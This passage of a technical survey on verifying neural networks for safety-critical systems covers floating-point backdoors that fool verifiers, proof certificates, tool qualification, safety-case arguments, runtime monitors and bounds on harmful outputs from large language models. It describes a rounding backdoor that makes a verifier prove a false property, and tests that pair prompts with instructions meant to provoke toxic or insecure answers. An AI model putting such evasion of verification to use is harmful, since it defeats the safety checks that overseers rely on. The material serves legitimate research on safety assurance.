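None of the eight environments that Szász and colleagues tried triggered the hardest version, so that failure remains theoretical for now. The precision backdoor worked as designed. They attribute the four passes on the harder version to luck, because they had proved that the methods behind these verifiers are not guaranteed to cover every order.

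They describe two earlier attacks, both from 2021. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in the verifier's solver, a component that verifiers based purely on bound propagation don't have. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in precision between the verifier and the deployed program.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce weights of 16 million that cancel exactly, so the full backdoor needs an attacker. A parking team could be exposed to one if it starts from weights that somebody else published. Without an attacker, rounding matters mainly when the network's answer is close to changing. Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2025), cited by Szász and colleagues, showed that changing the order of operations is enough to create adversarial inputs.

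A margin helps when the network was not built to fool the verifier. If the deployed program's output never differs from the exact one by more than δ, the team can use the verifier to prove F(x) > δ instead of F(x) > 0. As with the comparison of trained and deployed models, the difficulty is proving that this bound holds for all inputs.

The competition's organisers faced a similar problem because they used to accept counterexamples that slightly missed the specified limits. One tool could therefore prove a property while another earned points for a counterexample to it. Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the limits. If the output violates the property only when a tolerance of 0.0001 is allowed, the tool keeps its points, but the result no longer counts against tools that proved the property.

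Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is sound for a deployed program whose order of additions is fixed, if the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. They don't offer a verifier that solves the problem, but the proof gives the parking team a reason to fix the compiled program and process one image at a time. The team could also use integer arithmetic, because integer sums are the same in every order unless they overflow. The verifier would then have to analyse the integer version of the network.

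### Proofs that a small program can check

A verifier can write down its reasoning as a certificate, which a much simpler program then checks. The worked network, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) with inputs between −1 and 1, shows how. To prove y ≤ 2.5, the verifier split the problem into cases. When both sums are positive, y = 2x₁, and a counterexample would have to satisfy

2x₁ > 2.5 and x₁ ≤ 1

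Multiplying the second condition by 2 gives 2x₁ ≤ 2, which contradicts the first. The certificate for this case consists of the multipliers 1 and 2. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever linear conditions contradict each other. In every case, the checker multiplies the conditions by their multipliers, adds the results and confirms the contradiction. It also confirms that the cases cover every possibility. These checks don't depend on how the verifier found the multipliers.

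*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) added certificates to the verifier Marabou and tested them on collision-avoidance networks. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 queries. Those verdicts were right, but some of the certificates were faulty. The certificates also did not cover preprocessing, which Marabou does before it starts recording the proof.

The checker could have bugs too. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) therefore presents one written in Imandra, a language in which programmers can also prove properties of their programs. The paper includes a machine-checked proof that the checker's core is sound. The checker uses exact arithmetic, which avoids rounding errors, and it accepted all 90 proofs from a robot-navigation benchmark. According to *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025), proving a whole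 verifier correct would be nearly infeasible because a mature verifier is a large library that supports many platforms.

The main drawback of proofs is their size. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a Marabou proof grows with the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of units. Few verifiers produce proofs at all. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) described Marabou as the only known proof-producing verifier, and Marabou did not enter the 2026 competition. NeuralSAT's developers have since published work on proofs, and the competition's organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

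Certificates would have exposed the pooling bug only if the checker had its own, correct definition of pooling. They also don't close the rounding gap, because a proof in exact arithmetic applies only to the network as computed without rounding.

### A verifier with a machine-checked part

Another approach is to prove part of the verifier correct once, before anyone uses it. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) does this for the partitioning engine of VeRAPAk, a verifier that splits the input box into smaller and smaller boxes until an exchangeable verification tool can decide each one. If the engine lost a box while splitting, VeRAPAk could report a region as safe without examining all of it.

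Davis and colleagues modelled the cutting step in Dafny, a language whose compiler checks proofs automatically. They proved that the smaller boxes fill the original one exactly, that no two overlap, and that the cutting ends. The model is about 400 lines long, 100 of them for the algorithm, and Dafny checks it in just over two minutes.

The proof does not cover:

- **the verification and attack tools**, which it assumes to be correct;
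- **the sorting routine** from the NumPy library that chooses which sides to cut;
- **floating-point arithmetic**, since the model uses exact numbers for the boxes;
- **the Python program** that people run.

To connect the model with the program, they ran each Python function on 100,000 generated boxes and found no violation of the proved properties. The tests have to allow small deviations for rounding. For example, if ordinary 64-bit Python cuts the interval from 0 to 1 into ten parts by VeRAPAk's formula, the sixth part ends at 0.6 and the seventh starts at 0.6000000000000001. This gap is harmless because no 64-bit number lies between the two, but the theorem that the parts leave no gap does not strictly hold for the program.

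The guarantee that the cutting ends is also weak in practice, because it relies on the limited precision of 32-bit numbers. The program repeatedly halves each pixel's range, which starts at width 1. For a handwritten digit with 784 pixels, it can make up to 149 · 784 = 116,816 successive cuts, which would produce far more boxes than any computer could process.

Davis and colleagues proved a useful result, but it would not have prevented any of the errors that Zhou and colleagues traced, which arose in calculating bounds.

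### Verifying the program itself

Software verifiers analyse source code, including its rounding, so in principle their proofs apply to the program itself. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on NeuroCodeBench 2.0, a set of 912 verification problems in C. The problems range from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters, and their correct answers are known from exhaustive testing or from how the problems were constructed.

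On average, a tool gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%, though results varied widely between tools. Roughly one in five of the verdicts given was therefore wrong, a much higher share than for the leading tools in the neural network competition. The tools could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. Many also lacked full support for the standard mathematical functions, but supplying code for these functions hardly helped.

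Most tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after the first version of the benchmark came out. The second version has had a more moderate effect. For now, a parking team could use these tools on an activation function or a small controller, but not on a detector.

Some neural network verifiers account for rounding. PyRAT's developers describe it as sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs but make no such claim for GPUs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the same problem for certificates based on Lipschitz bounds.

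### What safety standards require of a tool

Engineers have long relied on software tools to check other software. Safety standards specify when engineers must show that a tool is trustworthy before using it, a process called tool qualification.

Under ISO 26262, the team considers whether a fault in the verifier could introduce an error or leave one undetected, and how likely someone is to notice. If a proof replaces tests and no later step would catch a false proof, the verifier falls into the strictest class, TCL3. At the highest risk level, ASIL D, the standard then highly recommends validating the verifier or developing it under a safety standard. It gives less weight to past successful use at ASIL D than at ASIL A or B.

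Research groups rarely develop verifiers under a safety standard, so a team that relies on one usually has to validate it. The team can start with benchmarks that have known answers, such as SoundnessBench, but it also has to add networks like its own. For example, a validation suite would have missed the auto_LiRPA bug if every pooling layer in it had a stride equal to its window size.

In aviation, DO-178C and its companion on tools, DO-330, define five tool qualification levels (TQLs). A verifier that replaces only the check it automates needs TQL-5, the lowest. If the applicant also uses the proof to justify dropping other verification, the requirement rises to TQL-4 for software at levels A and B but stays at TQL-5 for levels C and D. Because EASA currently accepts no machine learning above level C, TQL-5 would be enough if these rules carried over to networks. TQL-5 mainly requires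 the applicant to document what the tool is supposed to do and show by testing that it does so.

That seems lenient for a tool whose false proofs might go unnoticed, but DO-333, the supplement on formal methods, also requires the applicant to justify that the method is sound. An applicant who wants to replace tests of the compiled program with analysis of the source code must also show that the proved property still holds after compilation. By the same logic, a proof about an ONNX file would need an argument that covers conversion, rounding and the order of additions.

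Certificates could make qualification easier. If an independent checker examines every proof, it would detect a false one, so under ISO 26262 the verifier can move to the lowest class, which requires no qualification. The team would then qualify the checker instead, and could keep using it when the verifier's developers release a faster version.

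## From verified properties to a safety claim

Suppose the parking team's tools have all done their job. The deployed network has passed the structural checks, and a sound verifier has proved robustness around thousands of labelled images. The safety goal is still that the car does not collide with a pedestrian unless it is standing still. To get there from the test results and proofs, the team needs five premises:

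1. The deployed network matches the intended architecture.
2. The stated properties hold on certain regions of inputs.
3. Those regions cover the inputs that the network meets in operation.
4. The properties are enough to meet the detector's safety requirement.
5. That requirement, together with the rest of the system, is enough for safety.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false, although the car might still be safe. The parking paper's sentence about correctness, verifiability and robustness covers at most the first two premises.

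### The network and its proofs

Structural checks and a fixed compiled program can make the first premise fairly secure, but even a network that matches its design depends on the ordinary code around it. In *Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan ran a commercial bug finder on the source code of the object detector YOLO. It flagged many places where the program releases memory without checking that doing so is valid, which could lead it to load wrong but plausible weights. In a webcam demonstration, two parts of the program could use the same image buffer at once, so the network might receive a corrupted image. Comparing operator graphs would reveal neither fault, but both are ordinary programming errors that conventional tools can find.

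The team has to choose the regions for the second premise. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes an alternative to balls around single inputs. A program groups nearby inputs that share a correct label, and a verifier tries to prove that the network gives this label throughout the region around each group. The paper applies this method to the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, using 2,662,704 labelled inputs, and reports proofs for 177 regions. The proofs rule out every wrong label in 125 of these regions, but only particular wrong labels in the other 52.

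Such a partial guarantee can be enough because some errors matter more than others. A car that mistakes a green traffic light for yellow stops needlessly, while a car that mistakes red for green may cause a crash.

The main objection to the second premise is that verifiers have reported false proofs and that rounding can invalidate true ones. A checked certificate and a second verifier with separate code both reduce this doubt. Any doubt that remains has to lower confidence in the final claim.

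### Do the regions cover real inputs?

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. An L∞ ball of radius 8/255 gives each number a range of at most 16/255, so the ball's share of the space of all such images is at most

(16/255)³⁰⁷² ≈ 10^(−3694)

Proofs around a billion images would raise the share of the space covered to about 10^(−3685). For the parking detector, whose images are 384 by 640 pixels, one ball fills about 10^(−886,520) of the space.

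The problem is much smaller for networks with few inputs. One of the ACAS Xu regions contains every input whose five normalised values differ from a given centre by at most 0.28 in total. If each normalised range has length 1, this region fills up to 0.05% of the input space, and about 2,200 regions of that size would have the same total volume as the space.

Defenders of robustness proofs can reply that volume is the wrong measure. Almost all possible images are coloured static that no camera will ever record, and real photographs occupy a tiny part of the space. What matters is the probability that the next image from the car park lies in a verified region:

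C = Σ O(x), summed over all x in the verified regions

where O is again the operational profile. C could be close to 1 even if the regions have almost no volume.

This reply is correct about volume, but the team still has to show that C is high. It can measure C by collecting fresh images and counting how many lie within ε of a verified one. For a ball of radius 8/255, every colour value in the new image must be within 8 brightness levels of the corresponding value in a single verified image. Moving a pedestrian half a step to the left or making a lamp slightly brighter will usually break this condition, so the count will probably be close to zero, except for near-duplicates such as neighbouring video frames.

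Even if real images vary in only a few ways, covering them can take too many balls. Suppose car-park images varied in ten independent ways, such as distance, light and clothing, and each ball covered a tenth of the range of each. Covering all the images would take 10¹⁰ balls, or 10²⁰ if they varied in twenty ways.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) use the related observation that images from different classes in real datasets are at least 2r apart, where r is usually three to seven times the radius that robustness researchers use. This supports giving every image in a small ball the same label, but it does not show that a new image will be close to a verified one. The observation also has exceptions, such as the pedestrian in a dark coat in a dark corner.

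*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher et al., 2020) documents TIGARS, a project on gaps in the assurance of self-driving vehicles. Khlaaf and Ryan, who worked on the project, find it "unclear what assurances, if any, a pointwise robustness analysis would provide". They list three problems with pointwise robustness, meaning robustness around individual inputs: meaningful regions are hard to define, the regions in use are arbitrary and conservative, and nobody can list all the future inputs around which the network should be stable.

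This doubt seems justified for a camera network whose only evidence is a list of verified balls. It is less convincing for networks with few inputs, where verified regions can cover a useful share of the inputs met in operation. Khlaaf and Ryan themselves call Reluplex promising for well-specified systems. The list also has some use for cameras, because a counterexample near an ordinary image is a definite fault.

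### Checking coverage while the system runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues accept that their evidence is conditional, and propose a run-time guard that checks whether each input lies in a verified region and takes a fail-safe action if it does not. The verified regions then don't have to cover every input, because gaps reduce the system's availability rather than its safety. This could work for a collision-avoidance network, but a parking car that compared raw images with verified balls would brake at almost every frame, because almost every image would fall outside them.

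A Lipschitz or smoothing certificate calculated for each frame avoids the need for stored regions, but a wrong answer can have a certificate too.

Bensalem and colleagues suggest comparing the network's internal values instead of pixels. Their monitor records these values for known inputs, groups similar ones and draws a box around each group. A box is positive if it represents correct decisions and negative if it represents wrong ones. The monitor accepts a new decision in a positive box and rejects one in a negative box. Statistics from the known inputs then bound the probability that a decision in a given box is wrong and the probability that a future input falls outside all the boxes. Bensalem and colleagues leave combining the two bounds to future work.

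This is more practical because images that differ in many pixels can produce similar internal values. But if the network fails to detect a pedestrian in dark clothes, its internal values may closely resemble those for an empty car park, in which case the monitor will accept the wrong answer.

### Turning robustness into a failure rate

*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) uses the share of inputs covered by proofs to bound a network's failure rate. For example, a network might take a single input that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. If the team has proved its answers correct on ten separate intervals of width 0.08, the proofs cover 80% of the inputs. The failure rate is then at most 20%, even if the network fails everywhere else.

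The bound depends on the verifier being right and on every input in an interval having the same true label as its centre. Zhao and colleagues therefore attach a confidence θ to it:

Pr(failure rate ≤ δ) = θ

where δ is the uncovered share, 0.2 in the example. They show the method for a uniform profile and note that others are possible. With a uniform profile over images, δ is practically 1, and the statement that the failure rate is at most 100% is useless. With a realistic profile, the team is back to measuring C.

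The framework then adds operating experience through conservative Bayesian inference. This method uses whichever prior belief gives the worst prediction while still fitting the team's partial knowledge. If the team is 90% confident that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, and assumes nothing more, it can claim an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) that the network will handle the next 1,000 inputs without failure. After 10,000 inputs without failure, the claim rises to about 90%. The calculation assumes independent inputs and an unchanging environment. Zhao and colleagues call a rigorous way of finding θ an open challenge.

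A later method drops the requirement for complete proofs. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and estimate the share of each cell that the network gets wrong. The failure rate is

λ = Σ O(cell) · u(cell)

where O(cell) is the probability that an input falls in the cell, and u(cell) is the probability of a wrong answer there. Dong and colleagues extended this method to make it more practical. They stress that u must count errors against the true label, not just changes of answer.

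Three large cells with invented numbers show how the sum behaves:

| Conditions | Share of operation | Wrong answers | Contribution to λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good light | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Dim light | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Dark corner | 5% | 20% | 1.00% |

The total is 1.32%, and three quarters of it comes from the rarest condition. If dark corners make up 10% of operation and good light 65%, λ rises to about 2.3% even though the network is the same. The operational profile therefore needs as much evidence as the network. Dong and colleagues estimate the profile from collected data with statistical density models.

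This answers part of the TIGARS doubt, because robustness results now contribute to a quantity that a safety case can use. But they contribute less than the number of samples suggests. The team can learn a lot about inputs close to one photograph by testing a thousand altered copies of it, but all the copies show the same pedestrian. As in ordinary statistical testing, the number of independent scenes in the data limits what the team can conclude about new scenes.

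### From a property to the detector's requirement

The fourth premise can fail even with perfect coverage. The competition's property for the small YOLO network requires that at least one box still report the same object. This would not be enough for the parking detector, whose requirement also limits errors in position, size and velocity.

Paterson and colleagues work through the steps for a detector of stop signs. They start with how many signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, and use the expected number of signs to find the acceptable chance of missing one. The camera records many frames of each sign, which leads to requirements for single frames:

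- The detector finds a stop sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.
- It reports a sign that does not exist in fewer than 1% of frames.
- It places signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

They then translate these into one requirement for the network, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. This score combines missed objects, false detections and box accuracy. The network must meet the requirement across the 1,728 combinations of the listed levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

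Each translation can lose information. At 30 frames per second, a false-detection rate of 1% per frame means a false sign about every three seconds, so the car's decision software has to wait for several detections before it acts. This works well if errors in successive frames are independent. But a detector that finds the same 19 of 20 signs in every frame also averages 95%, and could still exceed a mean average precision of 0.90, even though extra frames would not help it find the twentieth sign.

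Paterson and colleagues therefore require the team to validate the translation, through expert review or by simulating a system that only just meets the requirements. The team can also look for a weaker requirement, such as accepting any object list that makes the brake engage in time. A requirement like this is easier to prove and closer to what is needed for safety.

### From the detector to the car

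Assume-guarantee reasoning connects a component's properties to the system's. In its simplest form, the engineer shows two things:

- The rest of the system achieves the goal P if an assumption A holds.
- The component guarantees A.

Together they prove that the whole system achieves P, without the engineer having to analyse the network and the vehicle as one large model.

In Păsăreanu and colleagues' example, P is that the car stops within three seconds when a traffic light is red. The contract for the brakes and vehicle is that the car stops within three seconds if the network reports red. The contract for the network is that it reports red for every image of a red light in the verified regions. These contracts prove P only for images in those regions, so the system-level claim has the same coverage problem. For simplicity, the example also omits the distance to the light, which a real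 contract would have to include.

A team can also work backwards from the safety claim to the properties the network needs. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) first allows the network's estimates to be arbitrarily wrong, then works out what must be true of them for the system to stay safe. The team then knows which errors matter before it tries to prove anything about the network.

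If a network sometimes violates its contract, the contract cannot be used to calculate how safe the system is. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) replace the contract with probabilities. Their main case is TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading.

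For each true position and heading of the aircraft, one approach counts how often the network gives each possible estimate on a set of test images. A model of the controller and the aircraft turns these frequencies into the probability of moving from one state to the next. Multiplying the tables of these probabilities gives the chance that the aircraft strays too far within a set number of steps.

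The network's accuracy for heading was 91.25% on bright images and 53.87% on dark ones, so Watson and colleagues built a separate table for each. They calculated worst-case probabilities of leaving the permitted area during two periods of 20 steps, for aircraft that start in the stated position with a probability of at least 90%:

| Light in the two periods | Start on the line, pointing straight | Start near the line |
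|---|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% | 9.9% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% | 37.1% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% | 57.0% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% | 69.4% |
| All images pooled | 30.7% | 46.2% |

The pooled figure of 30.7% is ten times too high for bright light and far too low for darkness, so the fifth premise can be reasonable in one part of the operating domain and false in another. Even the 3% for bright light is much too high for an aircraft, so the useful result is the comparison between lighting conditions.

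They found a similar effect with a simulated race car. Its worst-case failure probability was 33.8% over four left turns and 6.9% over four right turns, although the same small network handled both.

A proven bound covers journeys whose conditions nobody can predict. If each period has a failure probability of at most p and leaves the system in a state that meets the starting condition again, the probability of at least one failure in k periods is at most 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, this bound is about 63% after 100 periods.

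The method needs only the network's outputs, so another architecture with the same table of errors as the 24-layer TaxiNet would get the same result. It replaces the premises about proved regions with the premise that the test images are representative of the taxiway. The model also samples a new error at each step, based only on the aircraft's state and the light. On a real taxiway, however, one long shadow could cause the same error in many successive images.

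Independence is a problem for backup systems too. Dong and colleagues use fault trees, diagrams that show how component failures combine into an accident, to divide a system's permitted risk among its parts. Suppose a detector misses 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and a backup sensor misses 1 in 100. If their failures are independent, together they miss 1 in a million. But if all the misses occur in the darkest 1% of encounters, the backup fails in all of those and the detector in 1% of them. Together they then miss 1 pedestrian in 10,000, the same as the detector alone. In their 2020 framework, Zhao and colleagues say that a hard input is likely to make both channels fail, and that this problem is unsolved.

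### Guarding a network that nobody trusts

Another approach is to make the system safe even if the network is wrong. The Simplex architecture has three parts: an untrusted high-performance controller, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches to the safe one in dangerous situations. Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built two such systems in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*. In both, the neural network runs in a separate part of the computer, so a crash or cyberattack there cannot easily affect the safety functions.

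The first system balances a pendulum on a rotating arm. Its state x consists of two angles and two speeds, from which the monitor calculates an instability index xᵀPx. The matrix P defines an ellipsoid of states from which the safe controller should be able to recover. The safe controller takes over if the index reaches 1, and the network regains control when the index falls below 0.1. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the network drove it towards instability, and switching to the safe controller restored its balance.

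The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor at up to 3 metres per second. Its monitor ignores the network and the camera. It reduces the readings of a laser scanner to three distances, and limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second, then to 1, and finally stops the rover as obstacles get closer. In the tests:

- The rover drove at a wall at close to full speed and stopped in time.
- When somebody threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle.
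- When a simulated attacker doubled the network's speed commands, the safe controller reduced them near the walls and the rover finished the course.

These are demonstrations, and Nesti and colleagues give no failure rate. They also admit gaps in the pendulum's guarantee. One bad command could carry the pendulum beyond recovery before the monitor reacts, so the monitor should predict the next state. They left this out because of tight time limits. They checked the ellipsoid by sampling its boundary in simulation, which found no unsafe states but does not prove there are none. For the rover, they kept the side safety distances small, because larger ones would have caused many needless stops in a corridor two metres wide.

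A guard of this kind suits the parking car quite well. At 2.8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 100 milliseconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in about 0.84 metres. If a laser scanner triggers the brake for any obstacle, the safety argument can rest on the scanner, monitor and brake, and depends little on the detector's architecture.

The guard needs its own safety argument, though. It cannot detect a child behind a parked car and may miss a low or transparent object. It also needs a safe action to switch to, which not every system has. The advantage is that these questions concern distances and braking, for which engineers can write specifications.

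### How to put a number on confidence

None of the premises will be certain, so some safety cases include a calculation of confidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use a Bayesian network, in which each node is a statement such as "the data are complete" and a table gives its probability for every combination of states of the nodes that influence it. They take the network's structure from a fault tree. Experts usually supply the initial probabilities, and simulation data can refine them later. While the car drives, a program enters the current weather, light and speed into the network and recalculates the confidence.

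A simplified network shows how much depends on the experts. Suppose two of them estimate the probability that the detector is robust, given two pieces of evidence:

| Evidence | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| The data are complete and the dropout spread is small | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Only one of these is true | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Neither is true | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If each piece of evidence has an independent 90% chance of being true, A's table gives a confidence of 88% and B's gives 70%. Even if both pieces are certain, B's result cannot exceed 80%. A 90% requirement could therefore be met under A's table, but no improvement to the detector would meet it under B's. The experts have in effect decided how strongly dropout and data completeness support robustness, which the evidence was supposed to settle.

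Data can correct the experts only if the data are good. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure completeness as the number of times relevant scenarios appear, divided by the total number of samples, so a thousand images of one relevant scenario would score 100%. The operating limits they learned from simulation also look odd. Under otherwise equal conditions, one rule excludes speeds above 43.79 km/h, while another allows speeds above 56.64 km/h if there is little rain. In heavier rain, the rules permit driving when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres and forbid it when visibility is better.

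Such models make judgements visible, which is a good reason to build them. A reviewer can see that an expert wrote 0.95, ask why, and try 0.80 instead, whereas an ordinary safety case contains the same judgement without a number. However, the model's output should be a range over plausible tables. A single figure would also need calibration, for example by checking that the detector fails in about 10% of the situations to which the model assigns 90% confidence. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrated their model in a simulator with changing weather but did not make this comparison.

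*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher et al., 2025) lists two alternatives to Bayesian networks. Dempster–Shafer theory can leave part of the belief unassigned, so a team could record 70% support, 10% opposition and 20% ignorance. Baconian methods count how many specific reasons for doubt the team has eliminated. In the paper's proposed framework, each claim has a minimum confidence, such as 0.95, and the team must reopen the claim if its confidence falls below that level in operation. Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far implemented only the design stage, for a robot that inspects nuclear stores.

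High confidence in every premise can still leave substantial doubt about the whole argument. If the team is 95% confident in each of the five premises, its confidence that all five are true could be as low as 75%, because in the worst case the 5% doubts add up to 25%. To guarantee 90% confidence in the whole argument, the team would need 98% confidence in each premise, including the one about coverage.

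## Transformers and large language models

General-purpose AI systems such as chatbots run on large language models, which continue a text one piece at a time. Nearly all of these models are transformers, networks whose central operation is attention. A safety case for such a model could include the parking paper's sentence about correctness, verifiability and robustness unchanged, but much less evidence would support it.

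### What attention does to a bound

A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each one into a list of numbers called an embedding. An attention layer calculates three further lists for every token i: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. It then computes

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(sᵢᵣ)

oᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ

where d is the length of the query and key lists. The second formula, softmax, turns the scores s into positive weights w that add up to 1. The output o is therefore an average of the values, in which tokens with better-matching keys count for more.

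The first formula is awkward for bound propagation because q and k both vary. If each lies between −1 and 1, two valid linear bounds are

qk ≤ 1 + q − k and qk ≤ 1 − q + k

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1 but the first bound allows 3. The second bound is just as loose at the opposite corner. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) mixes the two bounds in adjustable proportions and searches for the mixture that gives the best final result, much as newer versions of CROWN adjust their lines for ReLU. In six-layer text classifiers, the method proved robustness for embedding changes up to 3.6 times as large as with an earlier method that always used the first bound.

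Softmax loosens the bounds further if the verifier does not enforce the constraint that the weights add up to 1. Suppose the bounds on three weights are [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. Taken separately, these ranges allow the first two weights to be equal. But the three lower limits add up to 1, so the weights must be exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest possible bound from a separate range for each attention score. In small one-layer networks that distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, the bound raised the share of correctly classified images that could be proved robust from 20.3% to 77.8%, for pixel changes of up to 0.03. With all ten digits, the share rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. On synthetic attention problems, the proof rate was 18% with 4 tokens, 0.7% with 16 and zero with 32, even though the strongest attack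 still left a positive margin on average. This decline is discouraging for chatbots, whose prompts can run to thousands of tokens. Tighter bounds would have to account for how the scores depend on each other.

Layer normalisation is another obstacle, and researchers often simplify or replace it, as in the competition benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe. Liu and colleagues left out its division step. A proof about the simplified network does not automatically apply to the intended architecture. But layer normalisation also helps by limiting the size of its outputs, however loose the earlier bounds were. Before the layer's learned scaling, it produces d numbers that sum to zero and whose squares sum to at most d, so none can exceed √(d − 1), which is about 27.7 for d = 768.

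*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess et al., 2025) describes an alternative transformer design with modified attention, no layer normalisation and weights limited throughout training. With a Lipschitz bound below 10, a version with 145 million parameters predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary transformer. Matching the ordinary transformer's accuracy required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which makes any robustness radius calculated from it practically zero. The network's internal values stayed small in practice, so its true Lipschitz constant may be far lower, but nobody has proved that.

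### The largest networks with formal results

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* what they believe is the first end-to-end result for a language model with 124 million parameters. They used GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and let every number in every token's embedding change by up to ε. The last column below gives the share of cases that their attack failed to break, which is an upper limit on the proof rate.

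| Network | Property | ε | Proof rate | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny | The sentiment label stays the same | 0.002 | 95.0% | 98.0% |
| GPT-2 small | The predicted token still beats the other 19 most likely ones | 0.002 | 90% | 90% |
| GPT-2 small | The predicted token still beats the whole vocabulary | 0.002 | 40% | Not given |
| GPT-2 medium, 355 million parameters | Attention in the second layer stays on the same token | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% |

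These results are not quite proofs. The method replaces the layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues have a formula that bounds this error, but for the reported rates they estimated the error from samples. For GPT-2's output, they doubled the estimate. They found no counterexample in 450 checks. The GPT-2 output results cover only 50 prompts, with one predicted token each.

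### When the input is text

Zhang and colleagues calculate that the change permitted in that experiment, an ε of 0.001 to 0.002, is only 3–7% of the distance to the nearest swap of one token for another. The region around a prompt therefore contains no other text. A certificate for that region could help with rounding errors, or with an attacker who can alter embeddings directly, but it doesn't cover even one typing error.

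Certificates against word substitution cover changes closer to those a user might make. The engineer lists permitted synonyms for each word, and the classifier must give the same label for every combination. With four synonyms for each of 20 words, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, possible sentences. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (2025) trains text classifiers to limit how much such substitutions can change the output, and reports that this considerably raises certified accuracy. *S-GBT* (2026) also concerns certificates of this kind.

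These certificates suit a classifier that decides whether a film review is favourable, but requiring the same output is often wrong for an assistant that answers questions. "Is 5 mg a safe dose?" and "Is 50 mg a safe dose?" differ by one character and may need opposite answers. A model that explains how to make a poison whichever synonyms the request uses would earn a perfect certificate, as would a model that refuses every request.

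### Bounding the chance of a bad answer

Claims about a language model's behaviour concern its whole answer, which is usually random. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, picks one according to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible answers of just 32 tokens. A useful property is therefore an upper limit on the total probability of bad answers.

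*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The sum never exceeds the true probability of harm, even if the search is poor. The method can therefore show that a model is unsafe for a given prompt, but not that it is safe.

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gives lower and upper bounds on the probability that a language model's answer is acceptable. Its program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and passes complete answers to a checking program. If it has found acceptable answers with a total probability of 0.70 and unacceptable ones with a total of 0.12, the answers not yet checked account for the remaining 0.18, so the probability of an acceptable answer is between 0.70 and 0.88.

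They tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on 300 prompts per task, each combined with instructions meant to provoke bad answers. They called a prompt risky if the chance of an acceptable answer was below 90%, and safe otherwise:

| Model and task | Proved risky | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxic language | 279 | 1 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, insecure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |
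| Qwen3-4B, toxic language | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Qwen3-4B, insecure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |

The method works at this scale with about two minutes of computing per prompt, which is impressive. But "safe" here allows one bad answer in ten. The answers were at most 32 tokens long, and the search grows quickly with length. To prove a failure rate below one in a million, the program would have to resolve all but a millionth of the probability. In the toxicity tests, it left between a fifth and two fifths unresolved on average.

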